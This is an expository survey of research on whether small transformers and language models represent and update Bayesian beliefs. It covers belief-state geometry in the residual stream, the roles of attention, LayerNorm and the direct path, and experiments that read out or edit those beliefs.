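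Late in training, the bijection network's attention outputs spread out along a curve ordered by entropy. A single direction explained 84 to 90 per cent of their variance and correlated above 0.9 with the exact entropy. Between 100,000 and 150,000 training steps, predictions near the end of the sequences improved while the attention patterns barely changed. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the network first learns where to route information and then learns to represent the belief more precisely.

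But if inputs never repeat, the entropy in this task depends only on how many pairs have appeared, and the network receives each token's position. A direction that encoded only position would correlate with entropy just as well. Hidden Markov models provide a better test because their entropy differs between sequences at the same position. An intervention would be better still, like that of Mohammadpour and Franke, who shifted an internal quantity and checked whether the forecasts changed as Bayes' rule prescribes.

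### How training changes scores and values

In a companion paper, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive what gradient descent does to a single attention head. Let L be the loss and uᵢ its gradient with respect to the head's output at position i. Moving the output along uᵢ raises the loss, so a value vector is harmful if the product bᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ is positive and helpful if it is negative. The gradients are

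∂L/∂sᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ(bᵢⱼ − Σᵣ αᵢᵣbᵢᵣ)

∂L/∂vⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼuᵢ

and gradient descent moves the scores and values in the opposite direction. A position's score therefore rises if its value is more helpful than the weighted average. The value vector moves so as to reduce the errors of the positions that attend to it, in proportion to their weights.

Suppose two positions have weights of 0.5 and products of −1 and 1. A step of size one raises the score of the helpful position by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5, so the helpful position's weight grows to 0.73. Its value then receives more of the error signal from this query and adapts further to it, which makes the position even more helpful.

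Agarwal and colleagues compare this loop with expectation maximisation, the algorithm in Movellan and Gabbur's version of attention. Attention weights correspond to the sources' shares of responsibility for each data point, and values correspond to the sources themselves, which move towards the points they are responsible for. Agarwal and colleagues call the analogy structural because they do not derive a likelihood that each step is guaranteed to improve.

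Expectation maximisation also computes responsibilities from the observed data, while a language model computes its attention weights before the next token appears. In the alignment model of Deng and colleagues, which averages separate predictions from each source, the gradient for a score is exactly the attention weight minus the posterior probability of that source once the next word is known. In the earlier "cooling" example, the weights were 0.8 and 0.2 and the posteriors were 0.4 and 0.6, so the gradients are 0.4 and −0.4, and training shifts weight towards "refrigerator". Ordinary attention averages the values before predicting, so the same relation holds only to first order, when the values lie close together.

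The experiments in the companion paper give the analogy little support. The main one trains a single attention head, without residual connections or LayerNorm, to predict the next of eight symbols in a sequence where each symbol repeats with probability 0.3. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 2.058 with the same learning rate for all parameters and 1.970 with a rate ten times higher for the values, which the researchers call an EM-like schedule. Guessing all eight symbols with equal probability gives a loss of ln 8, or 2.079, so the first run had learned almost nothing. The higher rate for the values sped up early training, but a higher rate for every parameter might have done the same. In a smaller demonstration, attention concentrated on a few positions even though the targets were random labels and there was nothing to infer.

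The two gradient formulas are exact for a single head, and they apply whether or not the task requires Bayesian inference. They explain how scores and values specialise together, but not which computation the specialised network performs.

### Entropy, forecasts and beliefs

A network that infers correctly must match the exact entropy at every position, but a match doesn't prove that it infers correctly, contrary to Agarwal and colleagues' claim that the two are equivalent. After ten pairs in the bijection task, a network that gave a probability of 1/10 to each of the ten used outputs would have the right entropy and would never be correct. Cross-entropy training penalizes this mistake heavily, so it's unlikely, but smaller errors can also leave the entropy unchanged, such as swapping the probabilities of two states in the hidden Markov task.

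Even a perfect next-token forecast doesn't fully identify the belief behind it. For example, one coin might be fair, while another has either two heads or two tails with equal probability. The probability of heads on the first toss is 0.5 for both, but every later toss of the second coin repeats the first. Forecasts of longer continuations can therefore distinguish beliefs that give the same next-token forecast.

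Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recovered the beliefs implied by a trained network by having it continue a prompt many times and calculating the hidden quantity from each completed sequence. One network was trained on tosses of coins whose biases were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the proportions of ones in the completed sequences closely followed the exact posterior, which has a mean of 0.18. With an empty prompt, they followed the uniform prior. This is more direct evidence of a Bayesian update than matching entropy, because the method recovers both the prior and the posterior from the network's own output.

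The method works only if the generated sequences have the right symmetry. For coin tosses, a sequence's probability must not depend on the order of the tosses, at least in the long run. Aswadi and colleagues could not verify this symmetry for their trained networks. In a regression task, the recovered belief matched the exact posterior on familiar prompts, but matched neither of two reference posteriors on an unfamiliar one. They don't know whether the mismatch came from the network or the method.

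*Universal priors* (2026) describes a transformer that came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator on data like its training data. On inputs longer than those in training, its behaviour resembled an α-posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power α before multiplying it by the prior. With α = 1/2, for example, 20 observations would count as 10. Such a network would still update in the right direction as evidence arrived, but by the wrong amount.

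### Rules that training fails to find

In the original tasks, the kind of rule is always the same. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) makes the kind of rule uncertain as well. A mapping on 16 numbers is a rotation with probability one half, meaning that it adds the same constant to every number and wraps around at 16. Otherwise it is an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. The first pair determines the constant if the mapping is a rotation, but leaves the odds between the two kinds even. If the second pair fits the same constant, the odds in favour of a rotation become 15 to 1, because an arbitrary mapping would agree by chance only one time in 15. A third matching pair raises them to 210 to 1.

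They also tested multiplication by a constant, and mappings that swap the numbers in pairs, so that if 3 goes to 9 then 9 goes to 3. In one condition the tokens were ordinary numbers. In the other, the symbols for the numbers changed with each sequence, and for rotations a header showed which symbol stood for which number. The entropy errors, in bits, were as follows.

| Rule to tell apart from an arbitrary mapping | Ordinary numbers | New symbols in every sequence |
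|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplying by a constant | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Swapping in pairs | 0.011 | 0.009 |

An error of 1.28 bits on rotations is almost exactly what a predictor would get if it only eliminated used outputs and never considered rotations. Increasing the network from 2.8 million to 316 million parameters lowered the error only to 1.17 bits. Networks could learn each step separately. A network translated the symbols back into numbers with 100 per cent accuracy when that was the whole task, and networks learned the addition when the symbols kept the same meaning throughout training. But a network trained to do both steps together reached 18.6 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 6.25 per cent. Swapped pairs caused no trouble because the network only has to match the current input to an earlier output and retrieve the input that produced it, a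 lookup that suits attention.

The networks failed to learn mappings of the form ax + b, even with ordinary numbers. The error was 1.11 bits with 2.8 million parameters and 1.12 bits with 25 million. Dalal and colleagues did not try the gradual curriculum that had sped up learning of rotations, so the failure may be due to their training rather than to a limit of transformers.

The posterior predictive minimises expected cross-entropy even in the tasks where training failed. The original wind tunnels were favourable cases because the bijection task needs only a list of used outputs, and the hidden Markov task supplies the transition and emission probabilities in the header. Ordinary text has no such header, so a language model would have to infer both the hidden state and the rules for how it changes.

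### Few training tasks and many

A trained network can also generalise well by departing from the Bayesian solution for its training data. Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on prompts containing examples from a linear function, drawing its hidden coefficients from a fixed list of M possibilities.

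Two exact Bayesian predictors serve as references. A memorising predictor uses the list as its prior, and a generalising predictor uses the continuous distribution that the researchers drew the list from. Suppose the list contains only the slopes 1 and 3, and a prompt has many examples with a slope of 1.9. The memorising predictor assigns nearly all its probability to 1, the nearer slope, while the generalising predictor estimates about 1.9. The memorising predictor always does better on the training data, however long the list is.

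With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's errors were close to those of the memorising predictor. With enough tasks, its predictions diverged from that predictor's, and it could solve regressions with coefficients that were not on the list. For a small transformer, this change came at about 2^11.5, or 2,900, tasks. Raventós and colleagues called the result non-Bayesian, which is accurate if the prior is the list, but the same predictions are close to Bayesian if the prior is the continuous distribution. A claim that a network follows Bayes' rule therefore needs to specify the prior.

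*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) later confirmed the change for training tasks with more structure, and found that the threshold did not depend on the test tasks. Aswadi and colleagues also found the change in the recovered posteriors for regression, draws from an urn and Markov chains. In the urn task, it was visible in the posteriors but not in the comparison of next-token forecasts.

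They also reproduced an effect that Carroll and colleagues had reported in 2025. With 32 regression tasks, the network first approached the generalising predictor and then, with more training, moved towards the memorising one. Testing a network at only one point in training can therefore give a misleading picture of its final solution.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) offers an explanation based on how much data each solution requires. Its documents come from a mixture of D topics over a vocabulary of K words. To specialise, a network has to learn about DK word probabilities, and after NT training tokens (N documents of T tokens each) its excess loss is roughly

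DK / 2NT

With 100 topics, 50 words and 500,000 tokens, this is 0.005 nats. The amount of data needed for the general in-context solution does not depend on D. The general solution therefore appears first and lasts longer when there are many topics, but the specialised one replaces it with enough data. Transformers trained with different vocabularies, numbers of topics and document lengths followed the predicted curve.

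*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares the losses of four idealised Bayesian predictors as the number of training tasks grows. The best memorising predictor approached its final performance after about 100 tokens of context, while a generalising one needed about 10,000 to perform comparably. But a weaker memorising predictor got worse as the number of tasks grew, and the generalising one overtook it. A network that can't implement the best memorising solution may therefore do better on its own training data by generalising.

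*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats the choice between two predictors as a trade-off between loss and complexity, and uses Bayes' rule to predict which one a transformer will resemble. The predictions failed for 16-dimensional tasks with few training examples of coefficients. The two predictors had similar losses on these tasks and their code compressed to about the same size, but the transformers still favoured memorising, for a reason the complexity measure did not capture.

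## How small transformers store and update beliefs

Agarwal and colleagues judged their networks mainly by how uncertain the predictions were. Other researchers work out every belief an ideal observer could hold on a simple task, represent each belief as a point, and look for the same arrangement of points inside a trained network.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

The usual task is a hidden Markov process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. The resulting state then emits its own token (A for the first state, B for the second, C for the third) with probability 0.6 and each other token with probability 0.2. An observer who sees only the tokens has a belief state, a probability for each hidden state. These probabilities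 sum to one, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. A corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities. The general term for this shape, for any number of states, is a simplex.

Before the first token, the belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is A, the belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The forward algorithm then gives each later belief. Before the second token, the probability of the first state falls to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48, and the other two each rise to 0.26. If the second token is B, multiplying by the likelihoods 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and rescaling gives (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

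Every sequence of tokens leads to a point in the triangle. Together the points form a fractal, because each token maps the whole pattern onto a distorted copy of itself. The pattern depends only on the process, so researchers can calculate it before they train a network.

### Reading beliefs from the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on a version of Mess3 in which states persist with probability 0.9 and emit their own token with probability 0.85. They used linear regression to map the 64 components of the final residual stream to the exact beliefs, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the sequences also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression put every point near the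 centre. The pattern emerged gradually during training, whereas the mappings of Mikulik and colleagues had often fitted untrained networks as well as trained ones.

In Mess3, each belief gives different next-token probabilities, so a network that stored only those probabilities would show the same triangle. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many with the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the points recovered from the network agreed closely with distances between the exact beliefs (R² = 0.95) and much less with distances between the next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network had kept information needed only to predict tokens after the next one.

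However, this second pattern appeared only when the researchers joined the residual streams of all layers into one long vector, so the belief was spread across the layers. They also cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the task without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction doesn't require a linear representation. They did not test whether their networks used the representation to do Bayesian updates.

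A belief about many things could need more dimensions than a residual stream has. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent processes into single tokens, with a vocabulary of 432. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state, so a joint belief about all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the final residual stream, and the beliefs about different processes lay nearly at right angles to each other. Networks with 480-dimensional residual streams, wide enough for the joint belief, also kept the beliefs separate.

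The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. Because the observer doesn't know whether a token is noise, the beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, and keeping them separate loses some information. At every noise level, the networks still compressed to about ten dimensions early in training. With more noise, they later expanded, which recovered the lost information. The networks apparently tend to form separate beliefs even when these predict less well. Recurrent networks partly shared this tendency, so it isn't specific to attention.

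### What attention can compute in parallel

The exact update is sequential, since the belief after the tenth token depends on the belief after the ninth. Attention combines all past tokens at once, and in the first layer each token supplies only its own embedding. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the first layer computes an approximation in which every token corrects the prior independently of the others:

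r_d = π + Σ_s [P(S_d | z_s) − π]

Here π is the prior over hidden states, S_d is the state at position d, and the sum runs over the tokens z_s up to that position.

For Mess3, this sum has a simple form. Let x be the probability of moving to a particular other state, 0.15 in the example. After one step, a probability p becomes (1 − 2x)p + x(1 − p) = x + (1 − 3x)p, so its distance from 1/3 shrinks by the factor ζ = 1 − 3x. If b_z is the belief after seeing only token z, then

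r_d = π + Σ_s ζ^(d−s) (b_{z_s} − π)

For the sequence AB, ζ is 0.55. The A contributes 0.55 × (0.267, −0.133, −0.133), and the B contributes (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133). Adding both to the prior gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), which is close to the exact belief of (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

The approximation is worse when tokens repeat. After a long run of As, the exact probability of the first state levels off at 0.82, but the constrained value levels off at 0.93 because the sum ignores the overlap in the tokens' evidence. In the more informative process that Shai and colleagues used in 2024, the constrained update would give the first state a "probability" of 1.29 after two As. The constrained update therefore gives a point in the plane of the triangle, but that point can lie outside the triangle.

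(The paper also has a shorter formula for b_z, which it treats as equivalent. In the example this would give 0.52 instead of 0.6. For Mess3 the difference scales every correction by the same factor, so the predicted pattern keeps its shape.)

An attention head can compute this sum, since each term is a factor that depends on distance multiplied by a vector that depends on the token. Matching the terms to the head's output gives testable predictions. The weight on an earlier token should fall by the factor ζ with each further step, whatever the tokens are. The value vectors of identical tokens should be parallel, and the three tokens should point towards the corners of a triangle. For the current token, the match requires

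f(x_d) + α_dd f(v_d) = b_{z_d} − π

where f is a linear map from the residual stream to the plane of the triangle, x_d is the embedding, v_d is the value vector and α_dd is the token's attention to itself. The embedding arrives through the residual connection, so in this layer the residual connection carries part of the newest evidence. The prior is only the zero point of the map. This differs from the filter reading, in which the residual connection carries the prior and attention supplies the evidence.

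Piotrowski and colleagues trained single-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3. In the version worked through above, attention weights fell with distance at about the predicted rate and hardly depended on the tokens. Value vectors formed three clusters in the predicted directions. The embeddings were parallel to the value vectors, as predicted, but pointed the opposite way at the first two positions. The researchers could not explain this reversal.

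Between attention and the feed-forward sublayer, the residual stream closely matched the constrained pattern when states emitted their own token with probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The match gradually worsened outside that range. After the feed-forward sublayer, the stream matched the exact beliefs. Attention therefore combined the evidence approximately, and the feed-forward sublayer then corrected the result at each position separately. The published version extends the analysis to deeper networks, in which later layers refine the first layer's beliefs.

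The theory makes a more demanding prediction about processes that tend to leave their current state. If x is greater than 1/3, ζ is negative, so an A one step back is evidence against the first state now, and an A two steps back is evidence for it. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this alternation, but two heads can if their value vectors point in opposite directions and one covers odd distances while the other covers even ones. As the theory predicted, networks with one head learned an incomplete pattern and performed worse, while networks with two heads learned the expected solution. However, the researchers did not edit a stored belief in a trained network to see whether its predictions changed accordingly.

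The constrained update also can't explain every process. In the process where the third bit depends on the first two, a single token gives no information about the hidden state one step later. The corrections from earlier tokens are therefore all zero, although the exact belief depends on those tokens in combination. A network that predicts this process well must use some other calculation.

### One hidden cause and two effects

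Mohammadpour and Franke, who intervened on a stored belief in the experiment described at the start, also traced how their networks form that belief. Their training sequences consist of groups of three tokens in random order, one for a cause and one for each of its two effects. Each variable is either plus or minus. The cause is plus half the time, and each effect matches the cause with probability p. The three contexts have p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each has its own six tokens.

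When the cause comes last, the network has to infer it from the effects. With p = 0.8, each plus effect adds λ = log 4 to the log-odds that the cause is plus, and each minus effect subtracts λ, so two plus effects give log-odds of 2λ, which corresponds to a probability of 0.94.

The researchers trained 45 transformers, each with two layers and 16 components per token. In one context per network, they withheld training on inferring the cause from both effects. Whenever the cause followed both effects in that context, they excluded it from the training loss and prevented later tokens from attending to it. The network could still learn what one effect implied there. They used 15 random seeds for each choice of withheld context.

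Only one attention layer was useful in each network, the first in 31 networks and the second in 14, and its attention weights depended only on position. After this layer, the residual stream was almost exactly a sum of one term for each of the two observed tokens. On average, each term was 0.54 to 0.57 times as large as when its token appeared alone, so the layer roughly averaged the two tokens' contributions. Averaging discards information about how much evidence there was. If a plus effect counts as 1 and a minus effect as −1, then one plus gives 1, two pluses give (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and a plus and a minus give 0. Mohammadpour and Franke call the result a ternary belief because it records only whether the evidence favours plus, favours minus or is balanced.

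The final LayerNorm provides most of the missing amplification. Each token's vector also encodes which variable it represents. Once the mean is subtracted, the vectors for the three variables sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third. When a second effect arrives, the part of the residual stream that encodes the variable shrinks, while the part that encodes the belief stays the same size if the effects agree. LayerNorm divides by the size of the whole vector, so the belief becomes larger in the output.

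Suppose the variable part has length 2 after one effect, and the belief part has length 0.5 at right angles to it. The total length is √4.25, or 2.06. After a second effect that agrees with the first, the variable part has length 1 and the belief part is still 0.5, so the total is √1.25, or 1.12. Dividing by 1.12 instead of 2.06 makes the belief 1.84 times as large, close to the factor of 2 that Bayes' rule requires. If the effects conflict, the belief part is zero and stays zero after the division.

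LayerNorm thus acts as an evidence counter, with a shorter vector indicating more observations. Long and colleagues described an ordinary transformer as computing estimates without their precisions, but here the vector's length holds information that a precision would provide. The method works only because the three variables have different vectors, which cancel when averaged. It could not count a hundred observations of the same kind, because averaging identical vectors doesn't shorten them.

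Mohammadpour and Franke measured the residual connection's contribution by copying activity from a run on one sequence into a run on another. Copying only what the residual connection carried reproduced 47 per cent of the difference between the two runs' logits, and the useful attention layer accounted for the rest. The two routes therefore carried comparable amounts of evidence. Neither carried a detectable prior, because the prior in this task is even and its log-odds of zero add nothing to the sum. Mess3 also starts from equal probabilities, so neither experiment could show where a network stores an uneven prior.

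The intervention tested whether the stored quantity works as a belief about the cause. If the cause is plus with probability q, an unseen effect is plus with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Since 2q − 1 = tanh(Λ/2) for log-odds Λ, this relation becomes

tanh(Λ_effect / 2) = (2p − 1) tanh(Λ_cause / 2)

With p = 0.8 and one plus effect observed, the cause should be plus with probability 0.8, and the other effect should be plus with probability 0.68. Raising the belief that the cause is plus to 0.94 should raise the predicted probability that the other effect is plus to 0.76.

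The researchers added multiples of one unit of belief to the residual stream just after the useful attention layer. When the input contained one effect, each added unit shifted the log-odds of the cause by slightly less than λ. When it contained two, the shift was larger by about the factor expected from LayerNorm's amplification. The forecast for the unseen effect followed the equation across the range tested, most closely at p = 0.9. If the network had used unrelated directions for its two forecasts, shifting one would not have moved the other by the right amount.

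The networks partly transferred this inference to the withheld context. In that context, the log-odds were correct after one effect but fell short of 2λ after two agreeing effects. The residual stream had shrunk only 67 per cent as much as in the other contexts, so LayerNorm amplified the belief too little. The shortfall came from many small misalignments between the components' outputs. Forecasts in the withheld cases were still far better than a random baseline. The networks had learned similar representations of causes and effects in all three contexts, which let them reuse most of the calculation. However, a Bayesian reasoner who knew p would not have lost accuracy in the unfamiliar case.

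### Beliefs that can be read and beliefs that are used

The 2024 and 2026 studies by Shai and colleagues recovered beliefs from the residual stream but did not edit them. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used the 2024 Mess3 network to test whether editing the recovered beliefs would change the network's forecasts as Bayes' rule requires. They compared three ways of finding the beliefs: ordinary regression, as in the original study; ridge regression, which penalises large weights; and Distributed Alignment Search, which looks directly for directions whose activity can be exchanged between sequences to produce the right forecasts. All errors below are mean squared errors.

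| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the forecast after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed Alignment Search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression recovered the beliefs most accurately, but edits along the directions it found hardly affected the output. Ridge regression was less accurate, but edits along its directions steered the forecasts about a hundred times better. The plane found by ordinary regression was nearly perpendicular to the one found by the direct search.

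The reason lies in how regression weights a direction. Along each principal direction of the activity, the weight is

w = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is the direction's covariance with the belief, v is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is now the ridge penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and covariance 1, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.0001. Ordinary regression gives both a weight of 1, even though the activity along the second barely varies. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights become 0.99 and 0.0099. More data would not have fixed the problem in the Mess3 network, because Emneby and colleagues had already used every possible sequence of up to eight tokens.

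The network therefore uses a quantity that corresponds to the belief, but the original regression locates it poorly. The edits were made at the final LayerNorm, so they tested only the last step, where the network turns the stored quantity into a forecast. They did not test whether the network uses its current belief to form later ones. Since each belief in Mess3 corresponds to a single forecast, the edited quantity could equally be described as the forecast itself.

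In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that responded to each other's actions. Linear probes recovered the belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence, leaving the other unchanged. This closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the network's original forecast and the exact Bayesian forecast for the new combination of beliefs. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate forecasts, so the network had not just memorised a forecast for each sequence. The method did not work for every process they tried.

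In ordinary text nobody knows the exact beliefs, so it is harder to check whether they have been read or edited correctly. Levinson (2026) searched for belief-like triangles and higher-dimensional simplices in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes a model's activity using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Levinson grouped related features and kept 13 groups whose combined activity seemed to fill a simplex. If a group encodes a mixture of states, a position in the simplex should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test near the corners, in the interior, or in both, while none of three randomly formed groups did.

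Levinson also pushed the model's activity towards chosen corners and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched the corner's description. The best candidate, which seemed to encode grammatical person, scored 0.419. But one of the random groups scored 0.358, higher than seven of the eight candidates tested. The steering results therefore add little evidence beyond the prediction test, and Levinson says they do not prove that the model tracks beliefs.

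If the prompt contains sequences from a known hidden Markov process, researchers can calculate the correct belief and compare it with the model's activity. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used such prompts with Qwen3.5-9B and replaced the belief recovered from the model's activity with a different one. The model's forecasts generally moved towards those implied by the new belief, and a control with random beliefs showed no such shift. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studies eight dimensions of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. It measures how well a probe reads the belief from those dimensions and how reliably copying them between sequences changes the forecast as expected. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a proposed set of internal states must both be readable and predict the effects of interventions.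 These tests depend on processes with known rules, so success on them doesn't establish that a language model keeps similar beliefs about the topic or author of an ordinary text.

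## Residual contributions as additions to the logits

The last step of a language model is simple enough to separate into parts, because the token's embedding and every sublayer output contribute separately to each logit. This suggests another Bayesian reading of the residual connection, in which the direct path from the embedding to the logits supplies prior log-probabilities for the next token and attention heads add evidence from the context.

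### A product of factors

Let x be the embedding of the current token, and let c₁, …, cₙ be the outputs of all attention and feed-forward sublayers at its position. The final residual stream is x + c₁ + … + cₙ. Let S be the scale by which the final LayerNorm divides this sum. If S stays fixed at its value for a given input, the rest of LayerNorm can merge into the unembedding. With u_w as the resulting unembedding vector for token w, the logit is

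ℓ_w = (u_w · x + Σᵢ u_w · cᵢ) / S + b_w

where b_w is a constant that comes from LayerNorm's learned shift. Softmax turns the sum into a product. Leaving b_w aside,

p(w) ∝ exp(u_w · x / S) × Πᵢ exp(u_w · cᵢ / S)

Machine-learning researchers call a normalised product like this a product of experts. If two experts each give a token a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative 0.1, their normalised product gives the token odds of 81:1, or a probability of about 0.99. Averaging the two forecasts, as Deng and colleagues did in their translation systems, would leave the probability at 0.9.

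Suppose the direct path alone would assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three possible next tokens, and an attention head adds 2 to the third logit. This multiplies the third token's weight by e², or about 7.39. The weights are then 0.7, 0.2 and 0.739, and dividing by their total gives probabilities of 0.427, 0.122 and 0.451. In Bayesian terms, the prior odds were 7:1 in favour of the first token over the third, and a likelihood ratio of 7.39 in favour of the third made them almost even.

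In a real network, S depends on everything in the stream. If another component doubled S without otherwise changing the logits, all logits would halve and the probabilities would be 0.390, 0.209 and 0.401. The prior odds would shrink from 7:1 to √7:1, or about 2.65:1, and the likelihood ratio would shrink from 7.39 to 2.72. LayerNorm therefore acts as a temperature, dividing all logits by the same number and so weakening or strengthening both the prior and the evidence. Bayes' rule has no step that rescales both, and the α-posterior mentioned earlier reweights only the likelihood.

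The log-odds of two tokens are the difference between their logits, so researchers can calculate which earlier words shifted the odds towards one token over the other. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, did this for sentences in which grammar or the story determines the right word. In one, GPT-2 Small relied on "report", the head noun of the subject, to choose between "has" and "have". Across their test sets, the logit contributions identified the relevant words better than methods based on gradients or on deleting words from the input.

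The method also has to account for mixing between positions, because by the later layers the vector at one word's position contains information from other words. If that vector adds 10 to a logit and half of it comes from "upon", the method attributes 5 to "upon". The results suggest that the evidence comes from sensible places, but they don't test whether each word adds the amount that Bayes' rule would require.

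### When the sum follows Bayes' rule

Let t be the current token, and let e₁ and e₂ be two pieces of information from earlier in the text. For any next token w,

log P(w | t, e₁, e₂) = log P(w | t) + log P(e₁ | w, t) + log P(e₂ | w, t, e₁) + constant

If e₁ and e₂ are independent once w and t are known, the last log-likelihood simplifies to log P(e₂ | w, t). Two heads could then compute their contributions separately, and the difference between a head's contributions to two logits would be a log-likelihood ratio. Without this independence, the component that handles e₂ must leave out what e₁ already implied, or the sum counts some evidence twice.

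In the example, suppose two heads attend to the same earlier word and each adds 2 to the third logit. The third token's probability rises to 0.858, although one word justifies only 0.451. The 0.858 would be correct if the heads had responded to two separate words that were independent in this sense. A higher temperature can't fully correct the double counting. Halving all the logits lowers 0.858 to 0.645, which is still too high because halving also weakens the prior.

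Training can also avoid the error by making each head add 1, so that together they add the correct 2. Neither contribution would then be the log-likelihood ratio for the word that its head attended to. Logistic regression similarly fits all its weights together, so it can divide the weight between overlapping clues, whereas a naive Bayes classifier estimates a separate likelihood for each clue and adds the logarithms. Because a language model's parts are trained together, its final probabilities can be accurate even if no single contribution has a Bayesian meaning.

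### Bigrams and the direct path

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) begins with a transformer that has no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding matrix. This transformer is a bigram model, meaning that it predicts the next token from the current one alone. Minimising its loss requires the product of the two matrices to approximate the bigram log-probabilities, log P(w | t), the prior in the formula above.

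"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies small models with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward sublayers, and sets LayerNorm aside. It multiplies out the weight matrices to write the logits of a one-layer model as the direct path plus one term per head. Each head's term raises or lowers the probability of a next token when a particular earlier token is present. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, so attending to a word raised that word's logit. In a two-layer model, removing the paths through two heads in succession, with the attention weights frozen, had a fairly small effect on the loss. The direct path and single heads therefore accounted for most of the reduction in loss.

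Even in these tiny models, the direct path held only part of the bigram prior. Heads also used the current token to predict some of what came next, and the direct path covered the rest. Elhage and colleagues observed that it often stored pairs that general grammar doesn't explain, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Bigram plausibility influenced the heads' evidence as well as the prior, because a copying head attended mostly to earlier words that could plausibly follow the current token.

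The likelihood P(e | w, t) of an earlier token e can depend on the combination of the next token w and the current token t. A single head in a one-layer model can't represent this dependence freely, which explains some of the heads' errors. Suppose a head attends to an earlier "keep" and raises the logit of "mind" when the current token is "in" and of "bay" when it is "at". The head also raises the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at", because the current token affects how strongly the head attends to "keep" but not which logits it raises.

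Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for bigram predictions in fully trained models with up to about a billion parameters. They froze the weights and trained a mask that set most of them to zero, so that the rest would reproduce bigram probabilities. The mask did not cover the embeddings, unembedding or LayerNorm parameters. They then compared surprisals, the negative log-probabilities of the actual next tokens, with those of a bigram model. The table gives the correlations.

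| Model | Full model | Bigram subnetwork | Embeddings and unembedding alone | The same with a fitted linear map between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.305 | 0.615 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.936 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | 0.680 | 0.987 | 0.680 | 0.921 |

The direct path on its own is a poor bigram model. In two of the three networks, it matched bigram surprisals only about as well as the full model did, even though the full model predicts from the whole context. GPT-2's direct path is further limited because the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Before the division by S, the path has to give "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". But Pythia has separate matrices and did no better, so sharing a matrix can't be the whole explanation.

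The subnetworks needed about 10 million parameters to reach their best correlations, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia 1B, 0.17 per cent of the parameters outside the embeddings gave a correlation of 0.959. The first feed-forward sublayer contained the largest share of these parameters. The first layer also brought the residual stream closer to the final stream. In GPT-2 large, a linear map fitted from the embeddings to the final stream had a median rotation of 70.5 degrees, compared with 46.3 degrees for a map fitted from the first layer's output.

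A search over a billion weights can find patterns that the model never uses. Chang and Bergen reached a correlation of 0.896 even when they searched a randomly initialised Pythia 1B, so their removal experiments are more informative. Removing the bigram subnetwork from a trained model raised its loss about as much as removing a slightly larger subnetwork selected to preserve the model's own predictions. Removing the same number of random parameters from the same parts of the network had almost no effect.

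Trained models seem to rely on something like a bigram prior, but they compute much of it in the first layer. That part enters the logit sum as a sublayer output, alongside the evidence from context, so the direct path and the prior are not the same in these models. To keep the Bayesian reading, one could define the prior as everything that depends only on the current token, wherever the network computes it.

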